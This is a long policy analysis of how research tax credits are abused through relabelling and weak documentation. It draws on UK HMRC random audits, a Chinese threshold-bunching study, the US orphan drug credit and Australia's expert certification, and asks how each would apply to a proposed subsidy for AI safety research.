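Companies and their advisers complain that good research can lose the credit because of poor paperwork. After the poultry ruling, Moss Adams' *Tax Court Validates On-Farm R&D, but Denies Credits When Records Fall Short* (2026) warned that companies could lose legitimate credits without adequate documentation. Miller Canfield's *Seventh Circuit Decision Complicates Documentation of Research Activities for Tax Credit Purposes* (2023) argued that *Little Sandy Coal* left companies unsure what records to keep and arguably undermined Congress's aim of encouraging technological investment. These firms advise claimants, but they have a point. Engineers busy solving a problem may not record how many hours they spent on each part of it. A credit that a company can lose in court ten years later also gives it less reason to start a risky project.

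The judges thought the shipyard had surely done some research, but suspected that much of the redesign was ordinary manufacturing. Better records might have saved part of the claim, or confirmed that most of it was wrong. *Life After Little Sandy*, an advertising supplement from the Journal of Accountancy, puts the complaint more strongly and overstates what the judges accepted when it says that the court recognised the yard's work as qualified research but found that the records failed to prove it.

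The government replies that a company asking for public money should have to prove its case, since it chose the projects and employs the people who did them. The rules don't require any particular kind of record, only enough detail to show that the spending qualifies. Once a company has proved that it did qualified research, a court may estimate how much it spent, but the Seventh Circuit refused to accept the shipyard's percentages without supporting evidence.

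The government has the better argument for a safety credit, because payroll records often look the same for safety and capabilities research. But a large AI company can hire staff to document its projects, while a small safety lab might give up on a claim worth $100,000. A short form for small claims would help, and the IRS has already accepted that principle in Section G.

AI companies should also find it easier than shipyards to keep good records, because their computers log most experiments automatically. The logs usually don't include the reason for each experiment, but a researcher could write it down in a few minutes before starting. In *Spotting R&D Tax Credit Opportunities in Clients' Custom AI Projects*, Romine (2026) warns accountants that the evidence is hardest to assemble once the year has closed.

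## Measuring false claims in Britain and China

Court cases don't show how common false claims are. HM Revenue and Customs (HMRC), the British tax authority, measured this by auditing research claims at random. It found more than three times as much wrongly claimed money as it had previously estimated. In China, economists found signs of relabelling in companies' tax returns without auditing anyone.

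### The first random audit

Britain gives companies tax relief for research, often as a cash payment. In 2020-21 it ran one scheme for small and medium-sized companies and another mainly for large ones. HMRC screened every claim for signs of risk but could examine only a limited number in detail. It estimated that error and fraud, from honest mistakes to deliberate deceit, had cost £336 million that year, or 3.6% of the relief.

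HMRC then chose 500 claims at random from small and medium-sized companies, and compliance officers audited each one in full. As a result, HMRC (2023) raised its estimate for 2020-21 to £1.13 billion, or 16.7%. In the scheme for smaller companies, the estimated rate rose from 5.5% to 24.4%.

Checks on suspicious claims can't produce an estimate like this. HMRC's *Approach to Research and Development tax reliefs 2023 to 2024* (2024) counts about 61,000 claims in 2023-24, excluding those handled by its large-business teams. HMRC checked 9,700 of them, and 77% of checks led to a correction. The share of all claims that were wrong would be about 12% if every unchecked claim was sound, and 77% if the unchecked claims were as bad as the checked ones. Of 334 randomly sampled claims from that winter whose audits had finished, 33% were at least partly wrong, according to HMRC's *Annual Report and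 Accounts 2025 to 2026* (2026). The sample included extra high-value claims, so 33% is only a rough guide to the share of all claims.

### Who got it wrong

HMRC's second random audit covered claims that small and medium-sized companies made in 2021-22. It found that 49% of claims were fully compliant. In another 30% the company had done no qualifying research, and in the remaining 21% it had done some but claimed too much. About a quarter of the money was wrongly claimed.

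Caseworkers found indicators of fraud in fewer than 10% of cases, which made up around 5% of the value. These figures are low partly because caseworkers in the first audit classified a claim as fraud only if they had evidence that the company had deliberately misrepresented its circumstances. If a company had done no research but believed an adviser who said it had, its claim counted as an error.

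In an example from HMRC, an agent persuades a restaurant to claim for developing recipes. The restaurant receives £4,000 and pays the agent £1,600 of it. A year later HMRC rejects the claim, and the restaurant must repay the full £4,000 with interest. The agent has made money from a false claim, and the owner may never have understood the rules.

Small claims were wrong more often than large ones, as these results from the second audit show:

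| Research spending claimed | Number of claims | Fully compliant | No qualifying research | Share of value wrong | Amount wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| £10,000 to £20,000 | 8,800 | 47% | 43% | 50% | £20 million |
| £50,000 to £75,000 | 7,700 | 34% | 36% | 53% | £70 million |
| £100,000 to £250,000 | 14,300 | 44% | 33% | 43% | £270 million |
| £500,000 to £1 million | 5,800 | 53% | 17% | 28% | £260 million |
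| Over £1 million | 4,800 | 75% | 6% | 12% | £290 million |
| All claims | 84,300 | 49% | 30% | 25% | £1,330 million |

Claims above £1 million were the most accurate, but they accounted for more than a fifth of the money claimed wrongly. An authority that concentrated on the least accurate claims would spend much of its time on small sums.

Companies claiming for the first time got 64% of the value of their claims wrong, compared with 21% for companies that had claimed before. The error rate was 15% in manufacturing, 64% in wholesale and retail, and 91% in hotels and catering. It was only 22% for information companies, which include many software firms, but they claimed so much that their errors came to £410 million, more than those of any other sector.

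About half of the companies used a specialist research-claims agent. Those companies got 28% of the value of their claims wrong, compared with 21% for the others. The gap was much wider for claims of £100,000 to £250,000, at 57% compared with 11%.

Each of these figures is imprecise because HMRC split its sample into many small groups. For example, 29% of claims of £30,000 to £40,000 were compliant, compared with 58% of claims of £40,000 to £50,000. That gap is more likely to be due to chance than to a real difference in compliance.

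A large AI developer would have more in common with the largest claimants than with small ones. HMRC put the rate of error and fraud among large businesses at 1.3% for 2023-24, based on desk reviews of 106 claims, which are less thorough than full audits. More importantly, those businesses only had to show that their work was research, so the rate doesn't measure how often they would pass off one kind of research as another.

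### What HMRC changed

Before August 2023, around half of claimants sent HMRC no supporting information. They now have to file a form that describes their research projects, and they must meet several other new requirements:

- A named officer of the company has to take responsibility for the claim, so that an agent can't file one without the company's knowledge.
- The company has to name any agent who helped with the claim. HMRC can then look for agents whose clients keep making the same mistakes.
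- A company that is claiming for the first time, or after a long gap, has to notify HMRC within six months of the end of its accounting period. This makes it harder for agents to persuade companies to claim for work they did years ago.
- With a few exceptions, HMRC pays the company directly. Agents used to receive many payments on their clients' behalf, and more than 90% of claims that were fraudulent or looked fraudulent used such an arrangement.

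A cap introduced in 2021 also limited what smaller companies could receive in cash to £20,000 plus three times their payroll taxes. The government was worried about foreign companies that had few or no staff in Britain but routed business through the country to collect the relief. The cap works against these companies because HMRC can check payroll taxes without understanding the research.

HMRC also increased its compliance staff for research claims from about 100 in 2020-21 to more than 500. It wrote to 7,500 companies in the care home sector, where genuine research is rare but agents had been looking for clients. In 2023-24 its checks found £441 million of wrongly claimed relief, about £45,000 per check. At that rate, extra inspectors pay for themselves many times over, at least while false claims are common.

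Most of these changes make it harder to invent a claim or file one carelessly. Only the project descriptions, which the claimant writes, are directly relevant to relabelling.

### Whether false claims fell

HMRC's estimates have fallen sharply since the second audit. The figures for the two most recent years are projections, because HMRC hasn't finished auditing the claims.

| Year | Basis of the estimate | Error and fraud | Share of relief |
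|---|---|---|---|
| 2020-21 | Random audits | £1.13 billion | 16.7% |
| 2021-22 | Random audits | £1.34 billion | 17.6% |
| 2022-23 | Random audits | £759 million | 9.9% |
| 2023-24 | Random audits and desk reviews | £493 million | 6.4% |
| 2024-25 | Projection | £442 million | 5.3% |
| 2025-26 | Projection | £475 million | 5.3% |

All the estimates for audited years also use a separate method for large businesses, which HMRC improved for 2023-24 by adding the desk reviews. HMRC thinks the true cost for 2023-24 could have been anywhere from £297 million to £860 million. In the scheme for smaller companies, the rate fell from 14.7% in 2022-23 to 11.1% in 2023-24, but HMRC says the difference could be due to chance.

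HMRC believes the new form has reduced the number of false claims. This is plausible, since the third random audit covered claims filed after the form became compulsory. But HMRC was also hiring inspectors, writing to companies and restricting payments to agents at around the same time, so it is hard to say how much the form achieved by itself.

HMRC projected £1.05 billion of error and fraud for 2022-23 and £601 million for 2023-24, and both figures turned out to be too high. HMRC will probably not have audit results for 2025-26 until its 2028-29 report. A government that copied this system for AI safety research would wait about three years to learn how many claims had been false, and by then both the research and the ways of mislabelling it would have changed.

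The National Audit Office, which audits British government departments, still qualifies HMRC's accounts, meaning it won't confirm that all of the money went where Parliament intended. It does this because of error and fraud in research relief and in Child Benefit, a payment to families. Research relief has been a reason every year since 2019-20. The office's head has so far treated error and fraud above 1% of spending as serious enough to mention, but is considering a higher threshold because getting below 1% might cost more than it saved.

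### The cost to honest companies

When HMRC published the results of its first random audit, the Chartered Institute of Taxation's *Action on R&D error and fraud vital* (2023) argued that HMRC should tackle false claims without harming genuine ones. HMRC's checks seem to have burdened honest companies all the same. According to its figures, the average check in 2023-24 took 246 days, and 23% of checks ended without any correction. If that share held for all 9,700 checks, HMRC checked about 2,200 companies and found nothing wrong with their claims.

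Companies made 423 complaints about the checks that year, double the previous year's total. HMRC decided 475 complaints, including some older ones, and upheld 207. However, when companies asked for a formal review of a decision, HMRC's reviewers left it unchanged in 214 of the 251 cases they completed. The reviewers are independent of the original decision makers but still work for HMRC.

None of these figures include companies that gave up a valid claim because fighting for it would have cost too much. Advisers sometimes survey their clients about such problems. These surveys can show what goes wrong, but they don't reliably measure how often, because aggrieved companies are more likely to reply and the advisers earn fees from claims.

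The number of claims is a little more informative. Claims by small and medium-sized companies fell by about 23%, from 71,905 for 2021-22 to 55,325 for 2022-23. The value of claims fell most among those below £20,000, and in sectors such as hospitality and entertainment, where HMRC expects little research. So many of the claims that companies stopped making were probably false. But the second random audit had found that about half of claims below £20,000 were compliant, so the reforms may also have put off some honest companies.

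### What a competent professional could work out

HMRC's audit results depend on its caseworkers' judgement. HMRC adds an allowance for errors they may have missed, but caseworkers can also reject valid claims.

To qualify in Britain, a project has to seek an advance in science or technology by resolving an uncertainty that a competent professional in the field couldn't easily settle. This test is stricter than the one for the US credit, which doesn't require an advance in the field. Britain also excludes work in the arts, humanities and social sciences, so a safety subsidy that used the British definition would leave out a good deal of research on AI governance.

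A caseworker who isn't a professional in the field may find the test hard to apply, as *Get Onbord v HMRC* (2024) illustrates. Get Onbord had developed an AI system to check customers' identities and screen for money laundering. The company said that nobody else had such a product at the time, according to Buzzacott's *What does the Tax Tribunal of Get Onbord mean for R&D claims?* (2024). According to the tax information service Ross Martin, HMRC replied that Get Onbord had applied existing open-source code and AI to its own data, as any competent professional could have done.

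Both statements could be true, since a product may be unique because it is hard to build or because nobody else has tried. To decide which explanation applies, a tribunal has to know what was technically difficult when the work began, and in AI that can change within months.

The First-tier Tribunal, which hears tax appeals, decided for the company. It described one witness as honest and straightforward, but said his evidence "was of no real help" because he lacked scientific knowledge or experience, according to Stephen Relf of the accountants' professional body ICAEW. The accountancy firm MHA (2024) lists the shifting burden of proof among the key issues. A company has to prove its claim, but once it has produced credible technical evidence, HMRC needs its own evidence to rebut it. Matthew Greene, a tax disputes lawyer, complains that HMRC too often rejects claims by saying it has consulted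 "internal specialists". That may end an exchange of letters, but a tribunal will want to know what the specialists think and why.

Companies can't rely on winning this way. MHA says the ruling sets a precedent, but Relf points out that decisions at this level don't bind later tribunals. He cites Flame Tree, a publisher that lost its appeal partly because it couldn't prove a competent professional had been involved in the work. Another company lost in the First-tier Tribunal's *Beer Express Ltd v The Commissioners for HMRC* (2026) after a dispute over whether its work met the official tests.

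In a dispute over AI safety research, the people who knew most about the project would usually work for the claimant. Northmere's engineers could explain in convincing detail why a training method made their model safer. An inspector with no background in AI might suspect that they had developed the method to sell a better coding assistant, but would struggle to defend that suspicion under questioning. The government would need its own experts, preferably before it refused the claim.

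### A tax cut for reaching a threshold

Random audits find only what inspectors can recognise. In *Notching R&D Investment with Corporate Income Tax Cuts in China*, Chen, Liu and colleagues (2021) instead looked for relabelling in the tax returns of about 300,000 Chinese manufacturers a year from 2008 to 2011.

China taxed most companies' profits at 25% in this period, but high-technology companies could pay 15%. To qualify, a company had to spend a minimum share of its sales on research. It also had to employ enough graduates and researchers, sell mostly high-technology products and pass a special audit. The minimum depended on the company's size:

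| Annual sales | Minimum research spending | Increase in reported research, 2011 | Drop in other administrative costs at the threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under ¥50 million | 6% of sales | 10% | 1.4% of sales |
| ¥50 million to ¥200 million | 4% of sales | 17% | 1.3% of sales |
| Over ¥200 million | 3% of sales | 25% | 0.8% of sales |

The third column gives the estimated effect of the tax cut on companies near the threshold, including any spending they had relabelled.

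A company just short of its threshold had a lot to gain from reaching it. For example, a company with sales of ¥1 billion, profits of ¥100 million and research spending of ¥22 million, or 2.2% of sales, pays ¥25 million in tax and keeps ¥75 million. If it spends another ¥8 million on real research, its profit falls to ¥92 million but its tax falls to ¥13.8 million, so it keeps ¥78.2 million. If it instead relabels ¥8 million of office costs as research, it keeps ¥85 million. Both choices leave the company better off, but relabelling is more profitable unless the tax authority catches it.

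Many companies ended up just above their thresholds, a pattern economists call bunching. Small companies bunched at 6%, medium-sized ones at 4% and large ones at 3%, and none of the groups bunched at another group's threshold. Before 2008, large foreign-owned companies already paid low tax rates, so they had no reason to bunch and didn't. After a reform that year ended their special rates, they bunched at 3% too. This pattern is hard to explain by anything except the tax cut.

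### How bunching reveals relabelling

Suppose that 370 large companies, each with sales of ¥1 billion, report research spending of between 2% and 4% of sales. Without a tax cut, the numbers would decline smoothly as research spending rose:

| Reported research, as a share of sales | Companies expected without the tax cut | Companies observed |
|---|---|---|
| 2% to 2.5% | 120 | 90 |
| 2.5% to 3% | 100 | 50 |
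| 3% to 3.5% | 80 | 160 |
| 3.5% to 4% | 70 | 70 |

There are 80 fewer companies than expected below the threshold and 80 more than expected just above it, so the tax cut has evidently led about 80 companies to report more research. Economists can't observe the middle column, so they estimate it by drawing a smooth curve through the numbers of companies too far from the threshold to have responded to the tax cut.

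Bunching alone doesn't show whether the extra research was real. To test this, Chen and colleagues used the fact that Chinese accounts list research under administrative expenses, alongside items such as office equipment, business travel and managers' salaries. A company that does more research has no particular reason to spend less on travel. But if it relabels ¥4 million of travel costs as research, its other administrative expenses fall by ¥4 million.

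Suppose the 80 companies each needed to report about ¥4 million more research spending to reach the threshold, and that companies of this kind normally have ¥60 million of other administrative expenses. If the 160 companies just above the threshold average only ¥59 million, their combined expenses are ¥160 million lower than normal. That is ¥2 million for each of the 80 companies that moved above the threshold, which suggests that about half of their extra research was relabelled administrative expenses.

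In the real data, other administrative costs fell abruptly at all three thresholds. For large companies, the drop equalled about a quarter of the research spending they needed to qualify. Chen and colleagues found no sign that companies had moved other kinds of cost or understated their sales to raise their research share. Inventing expenses was also difficult, because the tax authority kept invoices from the companies' business partners and could notice purchases that no supplier had recorded.

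Some of the drop could have an innocent explanation. The tax cut may have prompted companies to find research costs they had previously recorded as general expenses, or to move real resources from offices to laboratories. Chen and colleagues repeated their analysis assuming that a quarter of the drop was innocent, and most of their results barely changed. They didn't test a much larger share, and it's impossible to determine the true share from tax returns alone.

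The method also can't identify which companies relabelled. In the example, 40 companies could have relabelled all the spending they needed while the other 40 did real research, or all 80 could have made up half the amount by relabelling and half with real research. Another 80 companies would have been just above the threshold anyway. A company that reported 3.1% might belong to any of these groups, and unusually low office costs might only mean it had moved to a cheaper building. A tax authority could use such signs to choose whom to audit, but it couldn't refuse a claim because of them.

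The method also needs a sharp threshold and a large number of companies. If only a dozen developers claimed a safety credit, three of them could easily land just above a threshold by coincidence. An inspector could still look for a matching fall in other spending. If Northmere's reported safety spending rose by $15 million in a year when its spending on coding research fell by the same amount, the inspector would have reason to ask whether anybody's work had changed.

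### How much was relabelled

Chen and colleagues built a model to estimate how much research was relabelled. In the model, each company weighs the tax saving against the cost of real research, the trouble of getting certified and the risk of punishment for relabelling. They adjusted the model until 30,000 simulated companies reproduced the main patterns in the data for large companies, including the bunching and the fall in administrative costs.

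In the model, relabelling made up an average of 24.2% of the research reported by companies that the tax cut attracted. The share was 4.3% for a company at the tenth percentile and 42.3% for one at the ninetieth. Companies with few promising research projects relabelled the most, since they had the least to gain from real research.

The 24.2% is a share of all the research these companies reported, most of which they would have done without the tax cut. The relabelled share of the increase could be much higher. The model also has the median company raising its real research by 16.4%. Suppose a company matched both figures and reported ¥100 million of research:

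- relabelled spending: ¥24.2 million
- real research: ¥75.8 million
- research without the tax cut: 75.8 ÷ 1.164 = ¥65.1 million

The company's reported research rose by ¥34.9 million, of which only ¥10.7 million was real, so relabelling would account for 69% of the increase. This is an illustration, not an average for all companies. In an earlier draft, Chen, Liu and colleagues (2018) attributed 30% of the increase to relabelling. The split between real and relabelled growth evidently depends a good deal on the model and what it includes.

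Chen and colleagues also used the model to compare a threshold with an ordinary credit, which pays a fixed percentage of all research spending. The ordinary credit stimulates research more cheaply where companies have little incentive to relabel. Where relabelling is common, a threshold may work better, because fewer companies qualify and the government can check each one more carefully. The all-or-nothing threshold in ARI's proposed AI credit would have this advantage only if the IRS closely examined every company that crossed it.

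In the simulations, a bigger reward increased both real research and relabelling. With the threshold at 6% of sales, cutting the special tax rate from 21% to 10% increased the relabelled share of reported research by almost ten percentage points. It also drew in less productive companies, for which real research was more expensive.

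## Expert agencies that certify research before a tax claim: orphan drugs and Australia

A tax authority with no AI experts could let an agency that has them decide whether research qualifies. In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) decides whether a drug is for a rare disease before the IRS pays a credit for testing it. In Australia, an industry body can rule on whether a company's work is research, and the tax office must accept the ruling. Arbel's proposed AI safety credit borrows from the American scheme, which works largely because officials can count how many patients have a disease.

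### How a company claims the orphan drug credit

An orphan drug treats a disease so rare that the maker may not sell enough of it to recover the cost of development. A claim for the credit goes through four steps:

1. The company asks the FDA to designate its drug for a particular disease, usually one that affects fewer than 200,000 people in the United States.
2. The FDA checks the number of patients and whether there is a scientific reason to think the drug could help them.
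3. If the FDA agrees, the company's spending on human trials of the drug for that disease qualifies from then until the FDA approves the drug for that use.
4. The company claims 25% of this spending on its tax return. The rate was 50% until Congress halved it from 2018.

If a company spends $4 million on trials before the designation and $20 million afterwards, its credit is $5 million, a quarter of the later spending. Because the company has to name the drug and the disease in advance, it can't search old records for trials to relabel, as it could under the ordinary research credit. The credit also doesn't depend on a baseline from earlier years, which a company could manipulate.

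The orphan drug credit is easy to administer because eligibility is based on how many people have the disease. Narotzki contrasts AI safety with drug research, where regulators have clear endpoints for judging results, but the credit doesn't depend on those endpoints, since a company can claim it for a drug that turns out not to work.

The FDA can check this number without knowing the company's motives. In a country of 340 million people, the limit is about 59 patients per 100,000, and reviewers can compare the company's estimate with published studies and patient registries. If one study finds 40 patients per 100,000 and another finds 80, the totals are 136,000 and 272,000, on opposite sides of the limit, but reviewers can resolve the disagreement by looking at how each study counted its patients.

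The IRS still has to check that the trials took place and cost what the company says. A company that tests one drug for both a rare disease and a common one could charge staff time to the wrong trial.

### How carefully the FDA checked

Applications for designation nearly tripled between 2008 and 2017. Congress's auditor, the Government Accountability Office (GAO), examined all 148 reviews that the FDA had completed by March 2018 for applications received in the last three months of 2017. GAO's *Orphan Drugs* (2018) found that reviewers generally applied the same two criteria, patient numbers and scientific rationale, but didn't always record or evaluate the background information they needed. The drug's US marketing history was missing from 48 reviews. According to Koblitz's *Orphan Report* (2018), at least 102 reviews were missing some information.

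More seriously, 23 of the 148 reviews had no independent check of the company's patient count, according to the Center for Biosimilars' *GAO Finds Trouble With Orphan Drug Designations*. KFF Health News' *The Orphan Drug Machine* reports that the FDA granted 26 designations despite gaps in the reviews.

These gaps don't show that any of the drugs were ineligible. The health department replied that early-stage drugs often have no regulatory history to record, according to RAPS, a professional society for people in drug regulation. Pharmaceutical Commerce's *GAO Mostly Okays FDA's Approval Process for Rare Disease Designations* concluded that the auditors had found little to criticise. In February 2019 the FDA retrained its reviewers and added boxes to the form so they could confirm there was nothing to report. Still, in about one review in seven, the experts had apparently relied on the applicant's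 own number, even though the criterion was easy to check.

The FDA was also short of time. By 2017, it had a backlog of 138 applications that were more than 120 days old. It cleared the backlog that August and set itself a 90-day limit for new applications.

### Small groups of patients and large profits

A company can try to bring a common disease under the limit by dividing its patients into smaller groups. The FDA accepts such a group only if something about the drug makes it unsuitable for the other patients. Suppose 500,000 Americans have a certain cancer and a drug blocks a protein that only 30% of their tumours produce. The drug could qualify, because it could help only 150,000 of them. If the drug would probably help the other 350,000 too, the company couldn't make it an orphan drug by leaving them out of the trial.

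Precision medicine has made this rule harder to apply because researchers keep finding new ways to divide a cancer by its genes. The FDA acknowledged the problem when it announced a public meeting on how orphan incentives should apply to drugs that target particular molecules. More than half of the drugs that gained orphan status from 2008 to 2017 were for cancers or blood disorders, according to KFF Health News.

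Another complaint is that companies collect the incentives for drugs that already make plenty of money. The cancer drug Avastin has nine orphan uses. Humira and Herceptin were already best-sellers for common diseases when the FDA approved them for rare ones. Revlimid, the top-selling orphan drug, had sales of $5.4 billion at $184,011 per patient, which implies about 29,000 patients. That was well under the limit, but the number of patients was no longer a good guide to whether a drug needed a subsidy.

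Several of the people GAO interviewed criticised companies for obtaining repeated designations for one drug. Many patient groups replied that companies would otherwise have little reason to test the drug in people with rare diseases. Their argument has some merit for the tax credit, which pays for a trial rather than for the drug. A company that already sells a drug to millions may see no profit in testing it on 5,000 more people, especially if doctors already prescribe it to them. Much of the criticism is about a separate incentive, the exclusive right to sell the drug for the rare disease, which can delay cheaper competitors.

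Under the 200,000-patient rule, neither agency asks whether the company would have run the trial without the credit. Congress assumed that companies need help to develop drugs for small markets, and it has accepted some waste where they don't.

### Australia's two agencies

Australia applies expert certification to research of every kind, so its officials have no simple number to check. Its Research and Development Tax Incentive cost between A$4.4 billion and A$5.4 billion a year from 2017-18 to 2020-21. A company decides which of its activities are research and registers them with a government board, Industry Innovation and Science Australia, within ten months of the end of the financial year. It then claims the incentive on its tax return. The industry department judges the activities on the board's behalf, and the Australian Taxation Office (ATO) judges the spending.

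Registration is weaker than certification because officials look closely at very few registrations. The national audit office, the ANAO, reported in 2021 that the department had registered 37,359 companies' activities over three years and refused 15. In 2019-20 a registration took five days on average. The department makes a formal ruling only if it examines the activities. It completed 440 examinations in the same three years, or about one for every 85 registrations.

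An examination takes much longer, averaging 200 days against a target of 90. In a sample of 53, the department had started work an average of 573 days after the company registered. Over four years it issued 283 findings, and all but 11 were that the activities were wholly ineligible. The spending involved came to A$3.4 billion. The department chose suspicious cases, and it usually stopped an examination once it was satisfied because it preferred not to issue a favourable finding, which would bind the ATO. The findings therefore don't show that nearly all Australian research claims are false.

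In seven of 14 abandoned examinations that the ANAO sampled, the files suggested the activities were probably ineligible, but the department also stopped these because the company had tried to follow the rules. That may be a fair way to treat an honest mistake, but it left the ATO with no finding it could use to refuse the claim.

Divided responsibility caused other problems. The ATO said it could vouch for companies' spending but not for their research, and the ANAO found no evidence that the two agencies had done any joint compliance work between July 2017 and June 2021. In four cases, worth A$978,075, companies had withdrawn their registrations but kept the money. The department hadn't told the ATO about two of the withdrawals, and the ATO hadn't acted on the other two. Both agencies now review claims regularly, focusing on larger businesses and high spending, according to the ATO's *R&DTI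 compliance approach* (2025).

The Board of Taxation's *Review of R&D Tax Incentive Dual Agency Administration Model* (2021) noted that most comparable countries use a single agency, usually the tax authority, but recommended keeping Australia's two, partly because merging them would be costly and companies wanted a period of stability. The Board also asked Parliament to relax the laws limiting what the agencies could tell each other. Its reasons for keeping two agencies would matter little to a country designing a subsidy from scratch.

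### What counts as an experiment

Australian law divides research into core and supporting activities. A core activity is an experiment that meets two conditions:

- Nobody could know the outcome in advance from current knowledge, information or experience. The company can find out only by working systematically from a hypothesis to an experiment, observation, evaluation and a logical conclusion.
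- The company's purpose is to generate new knowledge, which can take the form of a new or improved product or process.

The law excludes some work from the core category, including market research, social science and activities associated with complying with legal requirements. The last exclusion would be useful in a safety subsidy. If a law required Northmere to test whether each model could help someone make biological weapons, the company would have to run those tests anyway, so subsidizing them would add little research.

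Supporting activities are those directly related to a core experiment. If they are of an excluded kind or produce goods or services, the company must also show that its dominant purpose in doing them was to support the experiment. This is closer to a test of what a project is for than anything in the definition of core research, but like the tests for the US credit, it doesn't separate safety research from capabilities research.

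### Seven years of argument over a coal experiment

Moreton Resources planned to burn coal underground near Kingaroy in Queensland and use the resulting gas to generate electricity. It built a pilot plant and lit the coal in March 2010. The plant broke down five days later and contaminated groundwater. Moreton claimed the research incentive for monitoring and cleaning up the site in the three years to June 2014.

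In 2015 the industry board found that none of this work qualified, and in 2018 the Administrative Appeals Tribunal agreed. The tribunal concluded that the pilot plant was not a core experiment because Moreton was "testing the application of existing technology at a particular site and nothing more". It compared some kinds of testing to measuring a piece of string with a ruler, which isn't an experiment even if the person holding the string doesn't know its length.

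In *Moreton Resources Limited v Innovation and Science Australia* (2019), the Federal Court of Australia overturned that decision. The judges said nothing in the law excluded experiments on how an existing technology works at a new site. They also questioned the tribunal's description of the project because, according to Moreton's documents, the plant would be the first of its kind to power a gas turbine. The court sent the case back to the tribunal without deciding whether the work qualified.

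In September 2022 the tribunal accepted the monitoring, clean-up and project management as supporting activities, according to the government summary *AAT Decision*. InnovationAus' *Court ruling has big R&D impact* reports that Moreton had faced repaying A$9 million under the original decision. Moreton waited seven years from the first finding to learn that the work was eligible.

Specialists may see little research in applying a known technique to a new site, but the court asked only whether the work met the conditions in the statute. The same disagreement could easily arise over AI if, for example, Northmere tried a published set of jailbreak prompts on its new model. An AI expert might call this routine testing, while a judge might call it an experiment if the team had a hypothesis and couldn't have known the result. If Congress wanted the expert's stricter view to prevail, it would have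 to write it into the law, because a court could overrule experts who applied a narrower definition than the statute's.

Claimants can also challenge the experts. In *H2O Exchange Pty Ltd v Innovation and Science Australia* (2021), a company that had lost before the tribunal went to the Federal Court of Australia, where it disputed whether the expert witness had the relevant expertise and whether it was rational to accept the evidence.

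### Advance rulings

An Australian company that is unsure whether its planned research qualifies can ask for an "advance finding". A favourable finding binds the Australian Taxation Office. A safety subsidy would benefit greatly from a similar process, because companies would describe the purpose of their work before they knew the results.

Few Australian companies have used the procedure. The ANAO counted 95 applications in four years, and companies withdrew 47 of them before getting an answer. Of the other 48, the department approved 27 in full and five in part, found 13 ineligible and refused to rule on three. Many more companies apply for rulings on research done abroad, because they must get one before claiming for it.

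| Type of ruling | Cases, July 2017 to June 2021 | Average time | Overturned on internal review, 2019-20 and 2020-21 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advance finding | 95 | 224 days | None |
| Ruling on overseas research | 608 | 195 days | 25 of 37 |
| Examination of a registration | 457 | 200 days | 15% |

The times include any delays by companies in answering questions. The number of overturned overseas rulings is worrying, but companies probably sought review only when they had a good case, and some may have supplied new evidence.

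A biotechnology company told the Board of Taxation that it had waited 367 days for an advance and overseas finding, and had run short of working capital. Cochlear, which makes hearing implants, said that slow decisions were driving companies abroad. Applications also take time to prepare, and in a small survey by the department, 25 of 39 companies had spent more than 40 hours on one.

A delay of 224 days would be a particular problem in AI, because the model Northmere wanted to study might be out of date before an answer came. The agency could also have more work than Australia's, which completed about 12 advance findings a year. If 20 developers each sought rulings on five projects a year, the agency would have to make 100.

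Australia tried to speed up its rulings by hiring a private firm to do the assessments. The firm worked faster, but it didn't finish all of its cases, and the department thought it handled complex ones less well. Companies were happier when the department consulted Data61, the data science arm of Australia's national research agency, about difficult software claims. Many had complained that the usual assessors didn't understand their technology and relied on what they found on websites.

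### Recent changes

Australian companies still use consultants despite expert certification. The Strategic Examination of R&D independent expert panel's *Ambitious Australia* (December 2025) reported that 86% of businesses surveyed used them to claim the incentive. Most companies the panel spoke to paid their consultants a success fee of more than 10% of the claim. In 2021 the Board of Taxation had heard that such fees were becoming less common.

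The panel wanted to pay a fixed amount for supporting activities, in proportion to core research, so that officials and companies would stop arguing about them. The government's May 2026 budget went further. According to Baker McKenzie (2026), it would end payments for supporting activities from July 2028 and raise the rates for core research by 4.5 percentage points. Work like Moreton's clean-up would then receive nothing, however closely it was connected to an experiment.

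This approach may suit AI safety. Officials could pay a higher rate for red-team tests and nothing for the supporting software, data and management, which are harder to attribute to safety. Companies would lose some legitimate claims, but they would also have fewer ways to relabel other costs as safety work.

### What could replace the patient count

The obvious American certifier would be the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a unit of NIST that tests advanced models under voluntary agreements with developers. Britain's AISI has more direct experience, since it has already chosen alignment projects to fund. Either agency could judge a technical proposal better than a tax inspector, but it would need a criterion that didn't depend on applicants' stated motives.

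| Possible criterion | What an outsider could check | How it could fail |
|---|---|---|
| The company gives away its methods and code | Whether rivals can use them | Some findings are too dangerous to publish |
| The company studies a model it will never release | Whether customers can use the model | The lessons may improve other products |
| Companies publish little on the topic | The number of papers | Companies may publish less to keep the subsidy |
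| The method doesn't raise general capability | Test scores before and after | The scores don't exist when the company applies |

Free release seems the most promising rule because it discourages relabelling. Northmere would be much less tempted to report coding research as alignment work if it had to share the results with its competitors. A company could still claim for capabilities research that it was happy to publish anyway, so the certifier would still have to read the proposal. For dangerous findings, the certifier could accept confidential disclosure to other developers.

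Under its rule about groups of patients, the FDA asks whether a drug would work for the patients the company left out. An AI agency could similarly ask whether a method would be valuable to a customer who didn't care about the safety problem. A filter for nerve-agent recipes would qualify as safety research, but a method for stopping coding agents from deleting files by mistake probably wouldn't, because any programmer would pay for it.

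### When the certifier needs the companies

The strongest argument for expert certification is that somebody qualified would examine the plan before the company spent the money. A tax inspector reviewing the claim three years later has only records and recollections. There are also few enough large AI developers that an agency could examine every big project, which Australia couldn't do with more than 12,000 registrations a year.

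But a certificate covers only a plan, so Northmere could win approval for jailbreak tests and then charge its coding engineers' salaries to the project. Someone would still have to compare the approved plan with the payroll and computing logs. Australia's experience suggests giving one agency clear responsibility for that comparison and full access to the other agency's files.

A certifier could also become too dependent on the companies it judges. The FDA can look up patient numbers in published research, but an AI agency would often have to ask Northmere what its method did and whether it had made the model more capable. An agency that tests models by agreement with developers needs their goodwill, so it may be reluctant to refuse their claims. Staff who hope to work for those developers later also have a personal reason to be lenient.

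Outside experts would help only if they were independent. Data61 is a public body, but many of the people who know most about frontier models work for, or own shares in, the companies that build them. An agency could exclude reviewers with a financial interest, but it would have fewer to choose from. It could also send a random sample of approved projects to a second panel that didn't know the first decision. If the second panel often disagreed, Congress would learn that the certificates were unreliable before it had paid for many years of research.

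## Credits paid for test results: refined coal and HFC-23

A government could avoid judging what research is for by paying for a test result instead. The United States paid for test results with refined coal, which is coal treated with chemicals to pollute less when burned. Producers received about $7 a ton if a test showed that the treatment cut certain pollutants by set percentages. The coal rarely failed the tests, but at real power plants it cut pollution by about half the required amount or less.

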